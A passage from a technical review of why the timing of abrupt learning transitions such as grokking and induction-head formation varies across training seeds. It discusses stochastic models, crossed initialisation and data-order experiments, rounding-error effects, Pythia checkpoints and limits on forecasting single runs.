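If a run has the same small probability p of making the transition at each step, the mean and standard deviation of the transition time are both about 1/p, so the coefficient of variation is about 1. The most likely transition time is the first step, and about 9.5% of runs make the transition before a tenth of the mean time has passed.

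The timing varies less, relative to its mean, if the transition requires several such events in sequence. If each of n stages takes 1/p steps on average, the total has mean n/p and variance n/p². Its standard deviation is therefore √n/p, and its CV is 1/√n, or 32% for ten stages. Reaching 8%, the median CV in Kataria's grokking runs, would take more than 150 equal stages. A long fixed period followed by a single chance event could produce the same CV more simply.

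If k units search independently and any of them can succeed, the average wait falls by a factor of k, but its coefficient of variation (CV) stays at 1. In the growth models, by contrast, extra width makes the runs more alike without making them much faster.

### Grokking as a slow decay

These models describe learning from fresh examples, where the network cannot memorise a training set first. In some theories of grokking, the network generalises only after something left over from memorisation has decayed. Truong and colleagues propose such a law in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*:

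delay ≈ ln(V_mem/V*) / (2κ × learning rate × weight decay).

Here V_mem measures the overall size of the weights when the network has memorised the training set, V* is the smaller size at which it generalises, and κ is a measured constant. When the weights were kept from shrinking, none of six runs grokked, while all three normal runs did.

The delay is again a logarithm divided by a rate, but V_mem combines all the weights and cannot easily be close to zero. If V_mem is four times V* on average and varies by 10% between seeds, the delay varies by only about 7%. κ affects the delay more directly, since a 15% change in κ changes the delay by about 15%. Truong and colleagues found that κ had a CV of up to 15% within a setup. A decay of this kind would therefore produce moderate spreads without a long tail.

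Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2024), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, describe a decay with no spread at all in the limit of large networks and datasets. In their linear networks with a single output, the delay depends on r, the number of input dimensions divided by the number of training examples:

delay ≈ −ln(1 − √r) / [2η(1 − √r)²],

where η is the learning rate. At η = 0.01, this gives about 700 epochs for r = 0.5 and 56,000 for r = 0.9. Any seed effect must come from the finite size of the network and the training set.

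With few training examples, the choice of examples can account for all the variation in timing. *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent* (Žunkovič and Ilievski, 2022) solves a model in which the network places a boundary between two classes of points on a line, separated by a gap. The boundary starts on the wrong side of some training points and moves exponentially towards a final position that depends on the average of the training inputs. Training error reaches zero when the boundary passes the last misclassified training point, and test error reaches zero when it enters the gap. The time between the two does not depend on where the boundary starts, provided it starts by misclassifying at least one training point.

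The boundary takes a very long time to get there if the final position lies just inside the gap, and the network never generalises perfectly if it lies just outside. With two training points per class and an effective half-gap of 0.5 (the typical spacing of the points is 1), 73% of training sets lead to grokking. Among those, the chance of a long delay falls exponentially with its length, as in the first model. An exponential tail appears whenever the time is the logarithm of a random quantity that can come arbitrarily close to zero, so we can't tell from the shape of the tail whether that quantity came from the initialisation, the noise or the choice of examples.

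### Can data on many seeds tell the models apart?

The table compares the models' predictions as multiples of the median time. The first two rows use d = 10,000 and δ = 0.5, and the third is for large d and leaves out gradient noise.

| Model | Fastest 5% finish by | Slowest 5% take at least | Slowest 1% take at least | CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential growth, one overlap | 0.75 | 1.55 | 1.9 | 0.24 |
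| Exponential growth, eight overlaps | 0.87 | 1.17 | 1.26 | 0.09 |
| Growth proportional to m² | 0.34 | 11 | 54 | Undefined |
| One chance event | 0.07 | 4.3 | 6.6 | 1 |
| Ten chance events in sequence | 0.56 | 1.62 | 1.9 | 0.32 |

A single chance event is the easiest explanation to recognise, because only it would produce many very early transitions. Barak and colleagues looked for these early transitions in a million training runs on sparse parity. In this task, the input is a string of n bits, and the label indicates whether the number of ones among k particular bits is odd or even. The network must learn which bits matter, and knowing only some of them does not help it predict the label. If training were a blind search through the possible sets of k bits, the most likely finishing time would be the first step.

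The histogram had a long late tail but no successes near the start, as both growth models predict. In a million runs, the fastest should take about half the median time under exponential growth from one overlap, and about a seventh of the median under growth proportional to m². If a single chance event caused the transition, tens of thousands of those runs would have taken less than a tenth of the median time.

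A sequence of chance events would also explain the missing early successes, but other results from Barak and colleagues are strong evidence for gradual growth on this task. Runs that shared an initialisation finished at similar times even when they received different examples, which should not happen if lucky updates set the timing. Widening the network also brought diminishing returns, whereas a parallel search should keep getting faster. Finally, the weights moved steadily during the plateau, even though accuracy stayed at chance.

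The kind of growth is harder to identify, because both kinds are consistent with a long late tail. Plotting the survival curve on a logarithmic scale would help, since an exponential tail is then a straight line against time, while a power-law tail is a straight line against the logarithm of time. Gradient noise complicates this test because it can turn a power-law tail into an exponential one.

The grokking experiments have far fewer seeds, but they can rule out some explanations. The slowest of Manir and Rupa's five transformer runs on addition took 2.5 times as long as the fastest. If each delay were the wait for a single chance event, five delays would be that close together only about 2% of the time. For their four-layer network, where the ratio was 1.35, the probability is about 0.03%. The delays could still fit a fixed wait followed by a chance event, or several chance events in sequence.

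Exponential growth from one overlap does not fit the most regular runs either. To bring the CV down to Kataria's median of 8%, d would need to be about a trillion, compared with about 22,000 if eight overlaps are combined. The comparison is loose because Kataria's networks had to memorise before they generalised, but it suggests that their timing depends on an average over many random quantities rather than on one.

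About a hundred seeds of one setup would distinguish the simplest versions of the three models, provided that every run could last ten times the median transition time. If the transition depends on a single chance event, about seven runs would make it within a tenth of the median time, and probably all would make it before the runs ended. If growth is proportional to m², no runs would make it that early, but about five would not have made it by the end, or fewer if noise shortens the tail of late transitions. If growth is exponential, all the runs would make the transition between a tenth of the median time and ten times the median.

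## Does the spread come from initialisation, data order or rounding error?

In the growth models, random starting weights, noisy updates and the choice of examples can all produce the same kind of spread. Experiments must vary one source at a time to show which matters in practice. Most studies do not do this, because a single seed sets both the initial weights and the data order. If the transition happens 1,000 steps later with seed 2 than with seed 1, the delay could come from the weights, the data order or the combination.

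### The crossed design

Researchers can separate the effects of initialisation and data order by giving each its own seed and training every initialisation on every data order. The transition times in the following table are invented.

| | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initialisation A | 4,000 | 3,900 | 4,400 | 4,100 |
| Initialisation B | 4,500 | 5,000 | 5,500 | 5,000 |
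| Initialisation C | 5,600 | 6,100 | 6,000 | 5,900 |
| Mean | 4,700 | 5,000 | 5,300 | 5,000 |

Each time splits into four parts,

Tᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + cᵢⱼ,

where μ is the overall mean, aᵢ is the effect of the initialisation, bⱼ is the effect of the order and cᵢⱼ is the interaction, meaning whatever is left over. Initialisation A is 900 steps faster than average and order 1 is 300 steps faster, so together they should give 3,800 steps. The actual time is 4,000, so the interaction is +200.

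The nine squared deviations from the mean add up to 5.64 million. Initialisation accounts for 4.86 million (86%), data order for 0.54 million (10%) and their interaction for 0.24 million (4%). With one run per cell, the interaction term also includes any variation that neither seed controls, such as rounding error. Separating that variation from the interaction requires running the same cell more than once.

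A researcher who used the same seed for initialisation and data order would see only the diagonal of the table (4,000, 5,000 and 6,000 steps). Data order alone could have produced those three numbers. Fixing one source and varying the other is better, but the result can depend on which value is fixed. Across the three data orders, the standard deviation is 265 steps for initialisation A and 500 for initialisation B.

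### Runs that vary one source

Some of the grokking experiments vary only one source of randomness. Manir and Rupa changed only the initialisation and found CVs of 12% to 128% on addition. Ootani's runs all started from the same weights, but their transition times still varied widely. Ootani's seeds changed both the order of the training data and which sums it included, and the choice of sums may matter more. Initialisation and data can therefore each produce a wide spread alone. The experiments were not designed to compare sources, and their networks and tasks differ too much to show which is stronger.

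In the sparse parity experiment by Barak and colleagues, the closest thing to a direct comparison of timing, runs with the same initialisation finished at similar times even when trained on different examples. This suggests that initialisation is the main source of the spread on that task.

For language models, the PolyPythias release seems to include the runs needed to separate the effects of initialisation and data order. Besides the ordinary seeds, it contains six models with 160 million weights. According to *pythia-160m-seed1*, a documentation page from EleutherAI, the research group behind Pythia, three "data-seed" models vary only the data order and three "weight-seed" models vary only the initialisation. Van der Wal and colleagues list these models but do not analyse them separately.

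The weight-seed models do not match their documentation. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) compared the saved checkpoints and found that the three models have different random weights at step 0, but exact copies of the original Pythia-160M's weights at step 1. They confirmed that training continued from the copies by looking at rows of the input table that belong to no token. Training only shrinks these rows, and in the finished models they still point in the same direction as the copied ones.

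The three models therefore share their initialisation and data order with the original, but differ in the optimiser's stored state. Pythia's optimiser keeps a running average of past gradients (the directions that would lower the loss), and it had already stored one gradient from the discarded weights. That one gradient was enough to make the runs diverge. By the end of training, the weight-seed models' weights were about as far from the original's as the data-seed models' weights were.

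The data-seed models start from the original weights and use different data orders. Tang and colleagues expected each model to share its data order with the ordinary seed of the same number, in which case the two would have differed only in initialisation, but the orders do not match. The ordinary 160-million-weight seeds that Tang and colleagues checked have different initialisations, so the error does not undermine the main PolyPythias results.

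Tang and colleagues trained two replacement models with new initialisations on the original data order. These and the released models cover one initialisation with four orders and one order with three initialisations, which is one row and one column of a crossed table. Estimating the interaction between initialisation and data order would require training models for the other cells.

### A crossed experiment on fine-tuning

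In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned the larger BERT model with every combination of initialisation and data order. They used 25 of each for three tasks and 15 of each for a fourth, or 2,100 runs in total. Every run started from the same pretrained weights, so the initialisation seed controlled only the 2,048 weights of the final layer, about 0.0006% of the model.

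The table gives the average standard deviation of the validation score (the score on held-out examples) when one seed stays fixed, and the standard deviation over all runs. The scores are multiplied by 100.

| Task | Initialisation fixed | Order fixed | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising paraphrases (MRPC) | 5.8 | 5.9 | 6.1 |
| Recognising implication (RTE) | 6.6 | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| Judging grammaticality (CoLA) | 9.0 | 9.5 | 10.1 |
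| Sentiment of film reviews (SST) | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Dodge and colleagues conclude that initialisation and data order contribute comparably, though in the table neither contributes much alone. On RTE, fixing the initialisation lowers the variance by 1 − (6.6/6.9)², or about 9%, and fixing the order lowers it by about 6%. The remaining 85% or so comes from particular combinations of the two, or from randomness that neither seed controls. On the three smaller datasets, some runs failed and scored about the same as always giving the most common answer. Whether a run failed seems to have depended mostly on the combination of initialisation and order.

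Dodge and colleagues also tested whether some seeds are better than others by comparing the best with the worst, and found a significant difference for both initialisation and data order on all four tasks. This test is too lenient, because even if all 25 seeds were equally good, comparing the luckiest with the unluckiest would typically give a p-value of about 0.008. Five of the eight p-values are between 0.003 and 0.033, so they could easily be due to chance. The other three are much smaller (initialisation on MRPC and RTE, and order on SST). One initialisation also came first on two tasks, second on another and third on the last, which is unlikely to be luck.

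These figures all measure performance, not timing. But Dodge and colleagues released the training loss at every update and at least 30 validation scores for each run, so researchers could use the same data to find when each run began to improve.

### Changing only the order of additions

A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds after every operation, so the order of additions can change a sum. Suppose it keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. Real training uses about seven digits, so the errors are far smaller, but they occur in every sum at every step.

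Ootani tested whether such errors can decide whether a network groks, using the 12,000-weight model and addition modulo 10. A processor can split a long sum between several threads, which add up their parts separately before combining them. Changing the number of threads therefore changes the order of the additions and nothing else. The experiment had four steps:

1. Ootani took 300 seeds at a weight decay of 0.01, each fixing the data split and the batch order.
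2. Each seed ran with one thread, with four and with 16.
3. The runs with four and 16 threads gave identical results for every seed, because sums this small use no more than four threads. In a pair that Ootani checked in full, every final weight matched exactly. This makes hidden randomness elsewhere in the code unlikely.
4. Ootani then compared one thread with four, using the 70% accuracy threshold for grokking.

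For 49 of the 300 seeds, switching from one thread to four changed whether the model grokked. Of these, 21 grokked only with one thread and 28 only with four. One seed's best accuracy fell from 80% to zero, and another's rose from 25% to 100%. The total number of runs that grokked rose from 74 to 81, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.39, 95% confidence interval −2.2 to +6.9 percentage points).

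Ootani repeated the comparison with 100 seeds at a weight decay of 0.1, on a CPU and a GPU. The two used the same precision but added numbers in different orders. Nineteen outcomes flipped, while the total went from 86 to 85.

If rounding error alone determined which runs succeeded, two sets of runs with success rates of 74 and 81 in 300 would disagree on about 115 seeds. The actual runs disagreed on 49, or 43% of that, so the data split and batch order still accounted for more than half of the variation in outcomes. For the CPU and GPU, unrelated runs would disagree on about 25 of 100 seeds. The actual runs disagreed on 19, which is close enough that the seed may have had little influence there.

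These results come from one very small model, and many of its runs end near the threshold, where a single test answer can decide the outcome. Moving the threshold between 60% and 80% changes the number of thread flips from 45 to 62 and device flips from 8 to 23. Ootani points out that the flips do not depend on the overall success rate being close to one half, since they occur at rates of about 25% and about 85%. Individual runs can still be close to the threshold at either rate.

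The experiment also doesn't show whether rounding changed the timing. Training lasted at most 1,500 epochs, so a run that would grok at epoch 1,400 with one thread and 1,600 with four would count as a flip. A large fall in best accuracy could mean that the run would have grokked after the limit or that it would never have grokked.

A little evidence comes from a much larger model, Pythia-160M. Tang and colleagues retrained it with its original initialisation, data order and software, but on eight GPUs instead of 32, which changes how the gradients are added up. They then measured subliminal learning at successive checkpoints. One copy of the model learns to favour a certain animal and generates lists of numbers, and a second copy trained on those lists becomes more likely to name the same animal. The effect stays weak for much of pretraining and then rises sharply, at a time that varies between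 models.

The retrained model followed a path similar to the original's, although training on one model's numbers affected the other only about as much as if the two had seen the data in different orders. This suggests that the runs diverged without their timing changing much. However, this is only one rerun, and its checkpoints were at least 5,000 steps apart, so a delay of a few thousand steps could have gone unnoticed. Another rerun rose much less, but it used newer software with a different learning-rate schedule.

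### One changed weight

Rounding errors enter at every step, so it is hard to tell when a run is most sensitive to them. To isolate the effect of timing, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, trained an image classifier up to a chosen step t, copied it, and added a small amount of noise once to the weights of one copy. They trained both copies to the end on identical batches, with all other randomness removed. They then checked for a loss barrier between the two final networks, as Juneja and colleagues did with fine-tuned models.

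At the start of training, adding noise of 0.01% of the usual size of the initial weights, or changing a single weight, was enough to produce a large barrier. The same changes had much less effect after only 0.5% of training. Halfway through, the noise had to be about 10% of the initial weight size to produce a barrier.

The size of an early change had little influence on how far the networks drifted apart. When Kwok and colleagues plotted the distance between the copies over time, the curves for different amounts of noise were nearly indistinguishable. The distance also did not grow exponentially, contrary to what a simple theory of chaos would predict.

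The effects of different sources of randomness therefore need not add up. If changing a single weight is enough to send a run to a different solution, fixing the initialisation and the data order will not make the final weights agree. This fits a 2021 study by Summers and Dinneen, cited by Ootani, in which several sources of randomness, including the order of additions, each produced about the same variation. Similarly, one stray gradient moved the weight-seed Pythia models about as far from the original as a new data order did.

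Fine-tuning usually starts from a more stable point, but longer pretraining does not always increase stability. On two language tasks, the fully pretrained BERT model had larger barriers than earlier checkpoints.

### Different weights can still mean the same timing

Kwok and colleagues did not measure transition times, and a barrier between two networks is weak evidence of when each of them learned something. Two runs could acquire an ability at the same step but use different units or heads for it. In Trott's Pythia models, previous-token heads formed at similar times but in different layers.

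The exponential growth model shows why timing can be less sensitive to rounding error than the weights are. In this model, the transition time is ln(δ/m₀)/λ, where m₀ is the starting overlap. Changing m₀ by 0.01% shifts the transition by only 0.0001/λ, about 11,000 times less than the standard deviation across seeds of 1.11/λ. The shift is large only if the starting overlap is almost zero. A new initialisation therefore changes the timing a great deal, while a rounding error hardly changes it, even if the two runs later end with different weights.

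Ootani's flips, if they reflect delays, suggest that some networks are more fragile than this. A direct test would combine the two methods. It would use a setup in which nearly every run groks, change one weight in a copy of the network at step 0, train the original and the copy on identical batches, and record when each makes the transition. The typical difference within a pair, measured over many seeds, would show how much of the spread remains when the initialisation and data order are both fixed.

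## What makes timing stable in one setup and erratic in another?

The time of grokking varies by about 8% between seeds in some setups and by more than 100% in others, even though every run is exposed to the same kinds of randomness. In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic study of this contrast. They trained 40 seeds in each of six setups and compared the routes the runs took through training. They also changed the networks and training settings to see whether they could make an erratic setup stable or a stable one erratic.

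### Turning a run into a path

Their tool is the hidden Markov model, which van der Wal and colleagues later applied to the Pythia runs. It assumes that a run is always in one of a few states that nobody can observe directly. Each state has its own typical range for the quantities that researchers can measure, and its own probabilities of leading to each of the other states. Hu and colleagues used it as follows:

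1. At each checkpoint, they computed 14 statistics of the weights, such as their average size, their variance and how strongly each layer can stretch its input.
2. They rescaled each statistic to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 within each run.
3. They fitted the model to the runs, choosing the number of states by a score that rewards good predictions on held-out runs and penalises extra states.
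4. They labelled every checkpoint with a state, which turned each run into a sequence such as 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3.

A training map shows the states as points and the observed changes between them as arrows. The map is a straight line if every run visits the same states in the same order, and it forks if runs move from the same state to different ones. A detour state is one that some runs skip on their way to convergence, and runs that spend more time in it tend to converge later. Convergence time is when held-out accuracy first passes a threshold, which is 90% for the grokking tasks.

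### Forty seeds of each task

For modular addition, Hu and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the possible sums modulo 113. All runs started in state 1 and reached a low test loss in state 3, but by different routes. The last column shows how much the overall size of the weights changed when a run left state 1, in standard deviations.

| Route from state 1 to state 3 | Runs | Mean convergence time (epochs) | First change in weight size |
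|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2 | 1,810 ± 71.5 | −1.68 |
| Through state 2 | 34 | 2,950 ± 104 | −0.59 |
| Through state 5, then state 2 | 4 | 5,450 ± 313 | −2.08 |

The slowest group took three times as long as the fastest. Hu and colleagues do not say whether the ± figures are standard deviations or standard errors (the uncertainty of each mean). If they are standard deviations, the CV of all 40 runs is about 26%, and the route accounts for about 98% of the variance. If they are standard errors, the CV is about 32%, and the route accounts for about two thirds of the variance. Either way, the CV is between those of Manir and Rupa's four-layer network (12%) and transformer (44%), and it is calculated from eight times as many seeds.

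Most runs took the middle route, so a small sample could easily miss the others. A random sample of five of these 40 seeds would miss all four slow ones 57% of the time.

Hu and colleagues conclude that the fastest runs had a "just-right" drop in weight size after memorising the training set. The slowest runs seem to have overshot, since their weights grew again between state 5 and state 2 before the final decline. But only two runs took the direct route, and their difference from the 34 may have a simpler explanation. State 2 lies between states 1 and 3 in weight size, so the two fast runs may just have passed through that range too quickly to be recorded there. We can't tell from the map alone whether weight size caused the delay or was only correlated with it.

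The runs split even less evenly in sparse parity, where the networks had to find the three relevant bits among 40 using a fixed set of 1,000 training strings. One run went directly to the generalising state and the other 39 passed through the "detour". In modular addition, at least 34 of the 40 runs visited state 2, which also counts as a detour. Most runs in both tasks therefore took a detour, even though the word suggests an exception.

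In image classification, by contrast, ResNet18, a standard image network, followed a single path on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 categories) with all 40 seeds. So did a simpler network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. But these networks learn smoothly, so their convergence times mark a point in gradual improvement rather than a transition.

### Changing the setup instead of the seed

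To test whether the task determines stability, Hu and colleagues removed two components from ResNet18. Batch normalisation rescales the values inside the network using their average and variance over the current batch. Residual connections add a layer's input to its output, so signals can bypass the layer. With both removed, training stagnated for many updates on some seeds before the network began to generalise, and the map forked at the first state.

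| Route out of the first state | Runs | Mean convergence time (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Fast path | 29 | 3,530 ± 460 |
| Slow path | 12 | 7,260 ± 3,010 |

The counts add up to 41 because a run can take the slow path, return to the start and then take the fast one. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the relative spread is 13% on the fast path and 41% on the slow one, which makes the timing of slow-path runs much harder to predict. Those runs also transition later on average.

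The convergence threshold was 60% accuracy for the intact ResNet18 and 40% for the altered one, so their convergence times are not directly comparable. The appearance of long stagnation is still good evidence that the network's design matters, because the images were the same.

In the reverse experiment, Hu and colleagues added layer normalisation, which rescales the values within each example, to the modular addition transformer and cut the batch size from 2,048 to 256. The network converged about 30 times faster, and the map became a straight line. They report that sensitivity to the seed disappeared.

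The two changes were made together, so it is hard to tell which one produced the gain. One caption mentions a lower learning rate instead of a smaller batch, which adds to the doubt. With 3,831 training examples, the smaller batch also raises the number of updates per epoch from two to 15. If the 30-fold gain is measured in epochs, like the other times for this task, it is about fourfold in updates.

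The claim about seed sensitivity also depends on whether spread is measured in absolute or relative terms. The original runs took about 3,140 epochs on average, so the new ones would take about 105. Even with an unchanged CV of 26%, the standard deviation would fall from roughly 830 epochs to 27, and the learning curves would look almost identical on the old scale. Under the exponential growth model, a change to the setup that only speeds up growth reduces the standard deviation but leaves the CV unchanged, because the mean and the standard deviation are both proportional to 1/λ.

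Hu and colleagues' measure of how much two runs differ fell from 0.496 to 0.038. It compares the share of training that each run spent in each state, and fast runs can spend nearly all of their training in the final state whatever their relative spread. The new map also had three states instead of six, which left fewer points where runs could take different paths. So the absolute spread almost certainly shrank, but it is unclear whether the CV did. The ResNet18 comparison avoids the difference in state counts, because both of its maps had five states.

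Hu and colleagues conjecture that grokking results from a sharp loss landscape, where small changes to the weights change the loss a lot. Earlier research had linked normalisation and small batches to smoother landscapes. The conjecture is plausible, but they did not measure sharpness in these runs, and even if sharpness causes grokking, it may not explain why the timing differs between seeds.

### Why the path fits the convergence time so well

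Hu and colleagues also tested how well a run's path accounts for its convergence time. For each state k, they computed

P̂(k) = (number of checkpoints in state k) / (total number of checkpoints),

and fitted a linear regression from these shares to the convergence time.

| Setup | Map | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | Forked | 0.977 |
| Modular addition, stabilised | Straight | 0.514 |
| Sparse parity | Forked | 0.961 |
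| CIFAR-100 | Straight | 0.094 |
| CIFAR-100, destabilised | Forked | 0.905 |
| MNIST | Straight | 0.049 |

The R² of 0.977 is high largely because the share of training spent in each state already contains most of the information about convergence time. Suppose a run lasts 10,000 epochs and enters the generalising state at epoch 3,000. It has spent 30% of its training in the earlier states, and multiplying 30% by 10,000 gives back the convergence time. The fitted coefficients closely match this pattern. They are 0.98, 1.19 and 0.95 for states 1, 2 and 5, which come before generalisation, and between −0.20 and 0.18 for the other three. Time spent in any of the early states therefore counts about equally, and time spent afterwards hardly counts. The regression mostly recovers the convergence time after the fact, and Hu and colleagues state that they are not forecasting it from earlier checkpoints.

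The image classification runs all took the same path, so the shares varied too little to explain much, and the low R² values don't mean that those networks are unpredictable either. With 40 runs and five states, unrelated predictors would give an R² of about 0.10 on average, which matches the value for CIFAR-100.

Forks are also an imperfect sign of erratic timing. Hu and colleagues mapped five seeds of BERT and found a fork, with the average weight first rising in some runs and first falling in others, but the pretraining loss fell at about the same rate in all five. Timing can also be erratic without a fork. In the Pythia runs, Van der Wal and colleagues found forks only in the two unstable seeds with 410 million weights. The other eight followed a straight map, which means they passed through the same states in the same order, but not necessarily at the same times. Across those eight,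 the standard deviation of the time of the first change of state was larger than the mean.

The two unstable Pythia seeds left the common path long before their scores dropped, so training maps may provide some early warning. But van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of a run's 143,000 steps to predict its final scores.

### Batch size, learning rate and the length of the plateau

Later experiments give little evidence that smaller batches generally make timing more regular. In the induction-head runs by Aoyama and colleagues, the relative spread was about the same with batches of 16, 128 and 512 sequences. The two setups with the shortest contexts had the largest spreads, which makes context size a more promising explanation, but with three seeds per setup this pattern could be due to chance.

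A well-tuned learning rate does not guarantee repeatable results. *The FID Lottery* (2026) measures seed effects in image generators by FID, a score that compares the statistics of generated and real images. The relative spread across ten seeds did not dip at the learning rate that gave the best images. This fits Manir and Rupa's results, in which tuning the weight decay increased the CV on addition for both of their networks.

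The length of the plateau may matter more than any single setting. In *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026), a small network stayed on the plateau for about 1,600 steps with 10,000 training examples and about 3,950 steps with 20,000. With 36,000 examples, three seeds averaged 10,867 steps with a standard deviation of 3,349. That is a CV of 31%, but with only three seeds the true CV could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to almost 200%. The paper attributes the variation to the random time training takes to find a shallow escape direction, as in the growth models.

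Baherwani and colleagues removed such a plateau almost entirely. They trained transformers on cellular automata, rows of coloured cells in which each cell's next colour depends on a small window of neighbours in the previous row. The network had to learn which cells to attend to. Longer rows made the plateau longer, and with 512 cells no network made progress in 10,000 steps. Biasing the attention towards the correct window shortened the plateau to about 100 steps, whatever the length of the row.

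They averaged three seeds and report no spread, but a plateau of 100 steps leaves little room for timing to differ between seeds. The experiment suggests that timing becomes erratic when the network has to search for a rare attention pattern, and that helping with the search would reduce the variation in absolute terms. In ordinary language-model training, nobody knows the correct pattern in advance. Baherwani and colleagues tried a less direct form of help by training briefly on synthetic sequences before the text. Across four seeds, in-context repetition then appeared earlier, but pattern completion did not consistently do so.

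### Does the spread shrink as models grow?

The best evidence that larger models are more regular comes from the same group's Pythia tests, in which larger models acquired abilities earlier and in more of their seeds. The theory of wide networks would lead us to expect this, since more attention heads mean more chances of a good start. Results from Baherwani and colleagues' synthetic tasks partly agree. Adding heads of a fixed size consistently lowered the final loss, probably because each head is a separate chance to learn the pattern.

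Larger models can learn an ability earlier and more reliably without having a smaller relative spread. If they learn it in half the time with the same CV, the standard deviation in steps also halves. The spreads are also hard to compare across sizes, because the slowest small models never succeeded within the 143,000 steps and so have no recorded time.

Other measurements of Pythia suggest the opposite. The clearest case is the irregular changes of state at 410 million weights, but one irregular size at the top of the range is not enough to establish a trend. Trott measured how distinct each size's group of seeds was from the other sizes in the development of previous-token heads. This separation fell from 11.4 at 14 million weights to 3.37 at 70 million and 2.42 at 160 million, partly because seeds of the same size differed more and partly because the larger sizes resembled one another more.

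Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token probabilities of models trained with different seeds. Early in training, the models' predictions quickly became more similar, then quickly diverged, and then slowly converged again, except in the smaller models. Larger models reconverged faster. This is good evidence that size makes the final predictions more consistent across seeds, but two runs can end up with similar predictions after acquiring an ability at very different steps.

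In image generation, model size made no difference to how much scores varied between runs. *The FID Lottery* compares repeated runs of one model family at four sizes, with checkpoints every 100,000 steps up to two million. The standard deviation of the score stayed between about 1% and 2% of its mean at every size and checkpoint. The paper attributes this to the fresh noise in each batch, which neither longer training nor a wider network averages away.

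The average FID halved between steps 200,000 and two million. If it fell as a power law, the median spread of 1.3% in FID corresponds to a difference of roughly 4% in the number of steps needed to reach a given score. But FID improved smoothly, with no plateau, so this is only weak evidence about how abrupt transitions behave at scale.

Experiments on models with more than a billion weights are rare, and they report scores, not transition times. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained models with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, using eight seeds. Accuracy on many benchmarks varied greatly between seeds, even when the data order was fixed and only the initialisation changed. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, was relatively stable.

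*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports results from three seeds of a model with three billion weights. Without synthetic pre-pretraining, the seeds' average benchmark scores were 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, but their scores on a grammar test differed by 1.6 points. As with the Pythia benchmarks, averaging over many tasks hides some of the differences between seeds on each task. Neither experiment shows whether the seeds differed because some had acquired an ability later than others.

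Public evidence on timing from many seeds stops at 410 million weights, while the largest openly released language models have more than a thousand times as many. According to van der Wal and colleagues, ten runs of a seven-billion-weight model exist, but their checkpoints are not public. There are 21 checkpoints over 210 billion tokens, so they are about ten billion tokens apart if evenly spaced. Induction heads would probably have formed in all ten runs before the first checkpoint, though it might still be possible to estimate when later abilities appeared.

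## Does the spread set a floor on forecasting a single run?

Suppose someone wants to predict when the next run will make its transition. They know the setup, and perhaps how long earlier runs took, but nothing about this particular run. They cannot tell one new seed from another, so they have to give the same forecast f for all of them. Its average squared error is

E[(T − f)²] = σ² + (f − μ)²,

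where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the transition time T across seeds. Choosing f = μ removes the second term, but no choice of f changes the first. The root-mean-square error therefore cannot fall below σ. For anyone who knows only the setup, the spread across seeds is the forecast floor.

If the average transition comes at step 10,000, this floor is 800 steps at a CV of 8%, the median in Kataria's grokking runs, and 4,400 steps at a CV of 44%, the figure for Manir and Rupa's transformer on addition. A forecaster who has to estimate the mean from n earlier runs has a slightly larger error, σ√(1 + 1/n), which is 15% above the floor with three runs.

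The floor is an average, so the error on an individual run can be much smaller. If transition times are normally distributed, the best forecast based only on the setup is off by less than 0.67σ for half of runs. The floor also applies only to forecasts of single runs. The average time of 100 new runs has a standard deviation of σ/10.

*Signal and Noise* (2025) makes a similar argument about benchmark scores. It predicts the final scores of a model with 13 billion weights using scaling laws, which are formulas that extrapolate from small models to large ones. The large model's actual scores fluctuate over its last 30 checkpoints, and the paper hypothesises that this fluctuation is a lower bound on the prediction error. This noise occurs within one run rather than between seeds, but it would limit the forecast in the same way.

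### How information lowers the floor

A forecaster who knows more than the setup can do better. For any information I about the run, the variance of the transition time splits into two parts:

Var(T) = E[Var(T | I)] + Var(E[T | I]).

The first part is the average squared error of the best forecast that uses I, so its square root is the new floor. The second part is what the information has removed. (*A Tale of Two Variances* (2026) applies the same identity to final scores, to isolate the variance that comes from differences between training runs.)

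In the invented table of three initialisations and three data orders, the nine transition times have a standard deviation of 792 steps. Someone who knows the average transition time for each initialisation, and which initialisation a run uses, can predict that run's transition time with an error of 294 steps. Someone who has the whole table and knows both the run's initialisation and its data order can predict the time exactly.

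In a real experiment, a single seed usually fixes both, so knowing the seed removes all the variance in principle, apart from what rounding errors add. But nobody has a formula for predicting the transition time from the seed. Until someone trains with that seed, knowing its number doesn't improve the forecast, and the practical floor is still the full spread.

In the extreme case, a second run replays the first exactly, using the same seed, software and hardware and adding numbers in the same order. The transition then happens at the same step in both runs, so the conditional variance is zero, but the forecast requires a complete training run.

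Early checkpoints lie between these extremes, and how much they help depends on why the timing varies. In the exponential growth model, a forecaster who could measure the overlap m(t) at step t could calculate the remaining time as ln(δ/m(t))/λ, apart from the effect of later noise. If a single chance event triggers the transition, no early measurement helps, because a run that has gone 10,000 steps without the event has the same expected remaining time as a new run. If the transition requires ten chance events in sequence and a forecaster can see that eight have happened, the standard deviation of the remaining time is 45% of the original.

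The floor also falls as the run approaches its transition, and it reaches zero at the transition. A forecast error therefore means little without the lead time, the number of steps between the forecast and the transition.

### Early signals of grokking

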